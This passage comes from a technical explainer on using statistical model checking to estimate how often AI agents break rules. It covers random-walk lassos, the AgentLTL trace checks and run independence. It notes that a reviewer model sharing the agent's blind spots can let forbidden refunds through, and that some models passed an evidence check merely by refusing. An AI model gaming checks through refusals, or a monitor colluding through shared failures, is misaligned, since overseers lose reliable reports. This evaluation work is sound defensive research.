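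Each run is one observation, recorded as 1 if the run satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. For properties like this one, the method doesn't require the next step to depend only on the current state, so nobody has to merge an agent's histories into abstract states. The system only has to be executable, and it can have infinitely many states. However, a finite run must be enough to decide whether the formula holds. For this reason, *Dependability Analysis of Control Systems using SystemC and Statistical Model Checking* (2015) uses a logic whose operators have time limits, and an agent's step limit has the same effect.

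Legay and Delahaye also warn that the method can't handle systems in which some choices have probabilities and others don't. A simulated customer follows one mix of behavior, so the result applies only to that mix. If an attacker can choose what to write, the evaluation needs the worst-case treatment above.

### Random walks through a formal model

Statistical methods can also search a formal model that has no probabilities. In *Quantitative Model Checking*, Grosu and Smolka start at an initial state and pick each transition uniformly at random until the walk returns to a state it has already visited. They call the resulting path, which ends in a loop, a lasso. Repeating the loop forever gives an infinite run, so a lasso can also violate a rule that something must eventually happen. Their small example has four lassos, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and only one of the two rarest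 breaks the property, so each random walk has a 1/8 chance of finding the violation.

*Monte Carlo model checking* (2005) gives the number of walks as

M = ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

This follows from the earlier formula, where δ is the chance of missing a rare failure and ε is the failure rate. The formula is about the walks already taken, so it doesn't support the description of δ in the paper's abstract as the probability of finding a violation through further sampling.

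Grosu and Smolka tested their random-walk method on a standard puzzle in which philosophers sit around a table and each needs two forks to eat, with only one fork between neighbors. If everyone picks up the fork on the right, nobody can eat, and the system is deadlocked. For 16 philosophers, an exhaustive search ran for more than 20 hours, and for 20 it ran out of memory. The random walks found the deadlock among 40 philosophers in about 11 minutes, on the 209th walk.

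Random walks compare less favorably with exhaustive search when there is no violation to find. In a corrected version with eight philosophers, the exhaustive search proved in 58 seconds that no deadlock was possible. The 1,257 random walks took 162 seconds and, by the rule of three, could not rule out violations that a walk would find less than about once in 400 attempts. With 20 philosophers, the exhaustive search again ran out of memory, while the random walks took 19 hours.

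The probability of finding a violation this way can differ from the probability that it happens in use. In the original nine-state refund model, a walk reaches the unapproved refund if it picks the timeout from three options, then the insistent customer from two, then payment from two. That happens once in 12 walks on average, so 35 walks have a 95% chance of finding it. The real agent fails once in 10,000 conversations. Grosu and Smolka acknowledge that their probabilities may not reflect the system's actual behavior, and suggest using a Markov chain when the real probabilities are available.

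Choosing each option with equal probability can also make a violation harder to find. In *Uniform Monte-Carlo Model Checking*, Oudinet, Denise and colleagues (2011) consider a chain of states where each state has one step forward and one step back to the start. With 20 such choices, a random walk reaches the end about once in a million attempts. They instead count the lassos (paths that end in a cycle) beyond each option and choose options in proportion to those counts. Every lasso then has the same probability, about 1 in 20 here. This method requires knowing the whole graph in advance, so it could work for a formal model but not for an agent's tool-use tree.

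### A simulation with a language model inside

In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) applied statistical model checking to a classic simulation of segregation, in which about 320 residents live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbors belong to their own group. They let a small language model decide for one resident which neighbors were similar, and left the rest unchanged. The statistical model checker MultiVeStA reset the simulation and set a new random seed before each run, so that the runs would be independent.

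A comparison of 20 simulations of each version found no significant difference in the share of satisfied residents. All 20 runs took about 2 seconds with the original and 8,917 seconds with the version that uses the language model. At the slower speed, the 30,000 runs needed to find a failure that occurs once in 10,000 would take about five months.

The test was also too coarse to detect much, because it allowed confidence intervals up to 10 percentage points wide, while a single resident changes the share by only about 0.3 points. The language model could have misjudged its neighbors at every step without visibly affecting the result, unless its moves strongly affected other residents. The researchers had checked the model separately beforehand, and two smaller versions failed those checks.

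### Exact checks of recorded runs

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) grades an agent's runs without using another language model as a judge. It checks the recorded tool calls against rules written in temporal logic, such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation", so the same record always gets the same verdict. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial tasks that required 2 to 50 tool calls, with 360 runs per model in each setting.

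The checks revealed mistakes that the final answers did not. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of its runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Qwen3-Next-80B followed the procedures better but was right only 43% of the time.

Grading each recorded path exactly with the formula removes the judge's mistakes, but it adds no runs and gives no information about the paths the agent didn't take. If one of these models had followed a rule in all 360 runs, it could still break that rule in up to 0.8% of similar runs. AgentLTL's overall score is a weighted share of the rules followed, so an agent could score 95% and still have paid without an approval. For the stratified estimate, the tester therefore needs the verdict on the specific rule instead of the overall score.

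An answer can also pass an exact check for the wrong reason. One of Elkoussy and Perez's rules requires every file name, number or other identifier in an answer to appear in an earlier tool result. A refusal contains no identifiers, so it passes. When the researchers told the models to answer only from evidence, more runs passed, but for the larger models most of the extra passes were refusals. Their rules also don't cover timing or privacy.

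### Do dependent steps undermine the estimate?

Bensalem and colleagues argue that standard statistical guarantees don't apply directly to agents. They propose three layers of checks, on the agent's plan, its surroundings and its actions, and want to calculate the whole system's safety from that of its parts. They see three obstacles: each step of a run depends on earlier steps, margins of error widen as more estimates are combined, and layers that rely on the same language model can fail together.

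The first obstacle does affect anyone who counts steps. Suppose an agent's runs have ten steps, and in 1% of runs it misreads the task at the start and gets all ten wrong. Then 1% of all steps are wrong. A tester who treated the steps as independent would calculate that 9.6% of runs contain a mistake (1 − 0.99¹⁰), nearly ten times the true rate.

Counting whole runs gives the right answer because each run's outcome is one observation, no matter how its steps influence each other. If every run starts from a fresh copy of the same setup, with a newly drawn task and new random choices, the outcomes are independent and have the same probability of failure. Identical instructions can lead to different plans even when the probabilities stay the same, just as repeated throws of a die give different numbers. Bensalem and colleagues also object that the probabilities are changing, but the variation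 in plans is not evidence of this.

But the restart must be complete. Runs are no longer independent if the order database keeps changes from earlier runs or the agent saves notes for later conversations. The probability of failure changes if the provider updates the model halfway through the test. The setup must also match the one in real use. When Anthropic ran 227 coding tasks ten times each with different amounts of memory, up to five times the baseline, scores rose slightly as memory increased.

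In a stratified test, the forced branch must have the same failure rate as the natural one. That rate can depend on earlier steps, so it is safer to run each conversation from the beginning and inject the timeout than to start from handwritten messages.

The second obstacle is more serious when an estimate multiplies many rates. The refund agent's failure rate is the product of three rates. If each could be wrong by 20% in either direction, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.7 in 10,000, which is still a useful range. With ten such rates, it could be anywhere from a ninth of the estimate to six times the estimate. A tester can limit this error by using only a few branches and by counting how often a whole combination of events occurs in the logs, instead of multiplying a separate rate for each event.

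Whether shared failures make a calculation unsafe depends on how the parts fit together. In Bensalem and colleagues' design, every layer has to do its job. If the three layers work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all of them work with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

If three layers each work 99% of the time, the lower bound on all three working is 97%, however their failures are related. If they all fail on the same cases, the true figure is 99%, so the bound is too pessimistic but still correct. Bensalem and colleagues describe correlated failures as making the bound less tight without making it incorrect.

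With a backup, multiplying error rates can instead make the estimate too low. Suppose the agent requests a forbidden refund in 1% of conversations, and a second language model reviews every refund and misses 1% of the forbidden ones in a set of test cases. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000. But if both are the same model, and whatever leads the agent to request a forbidden refund also leads the reviewer to approve it, up to 1 in 100 conversations could end in a forbidden refund. The tester can avoid this mistake by running the agent and the reviewer together and counting the forbidden refunds that get past both.
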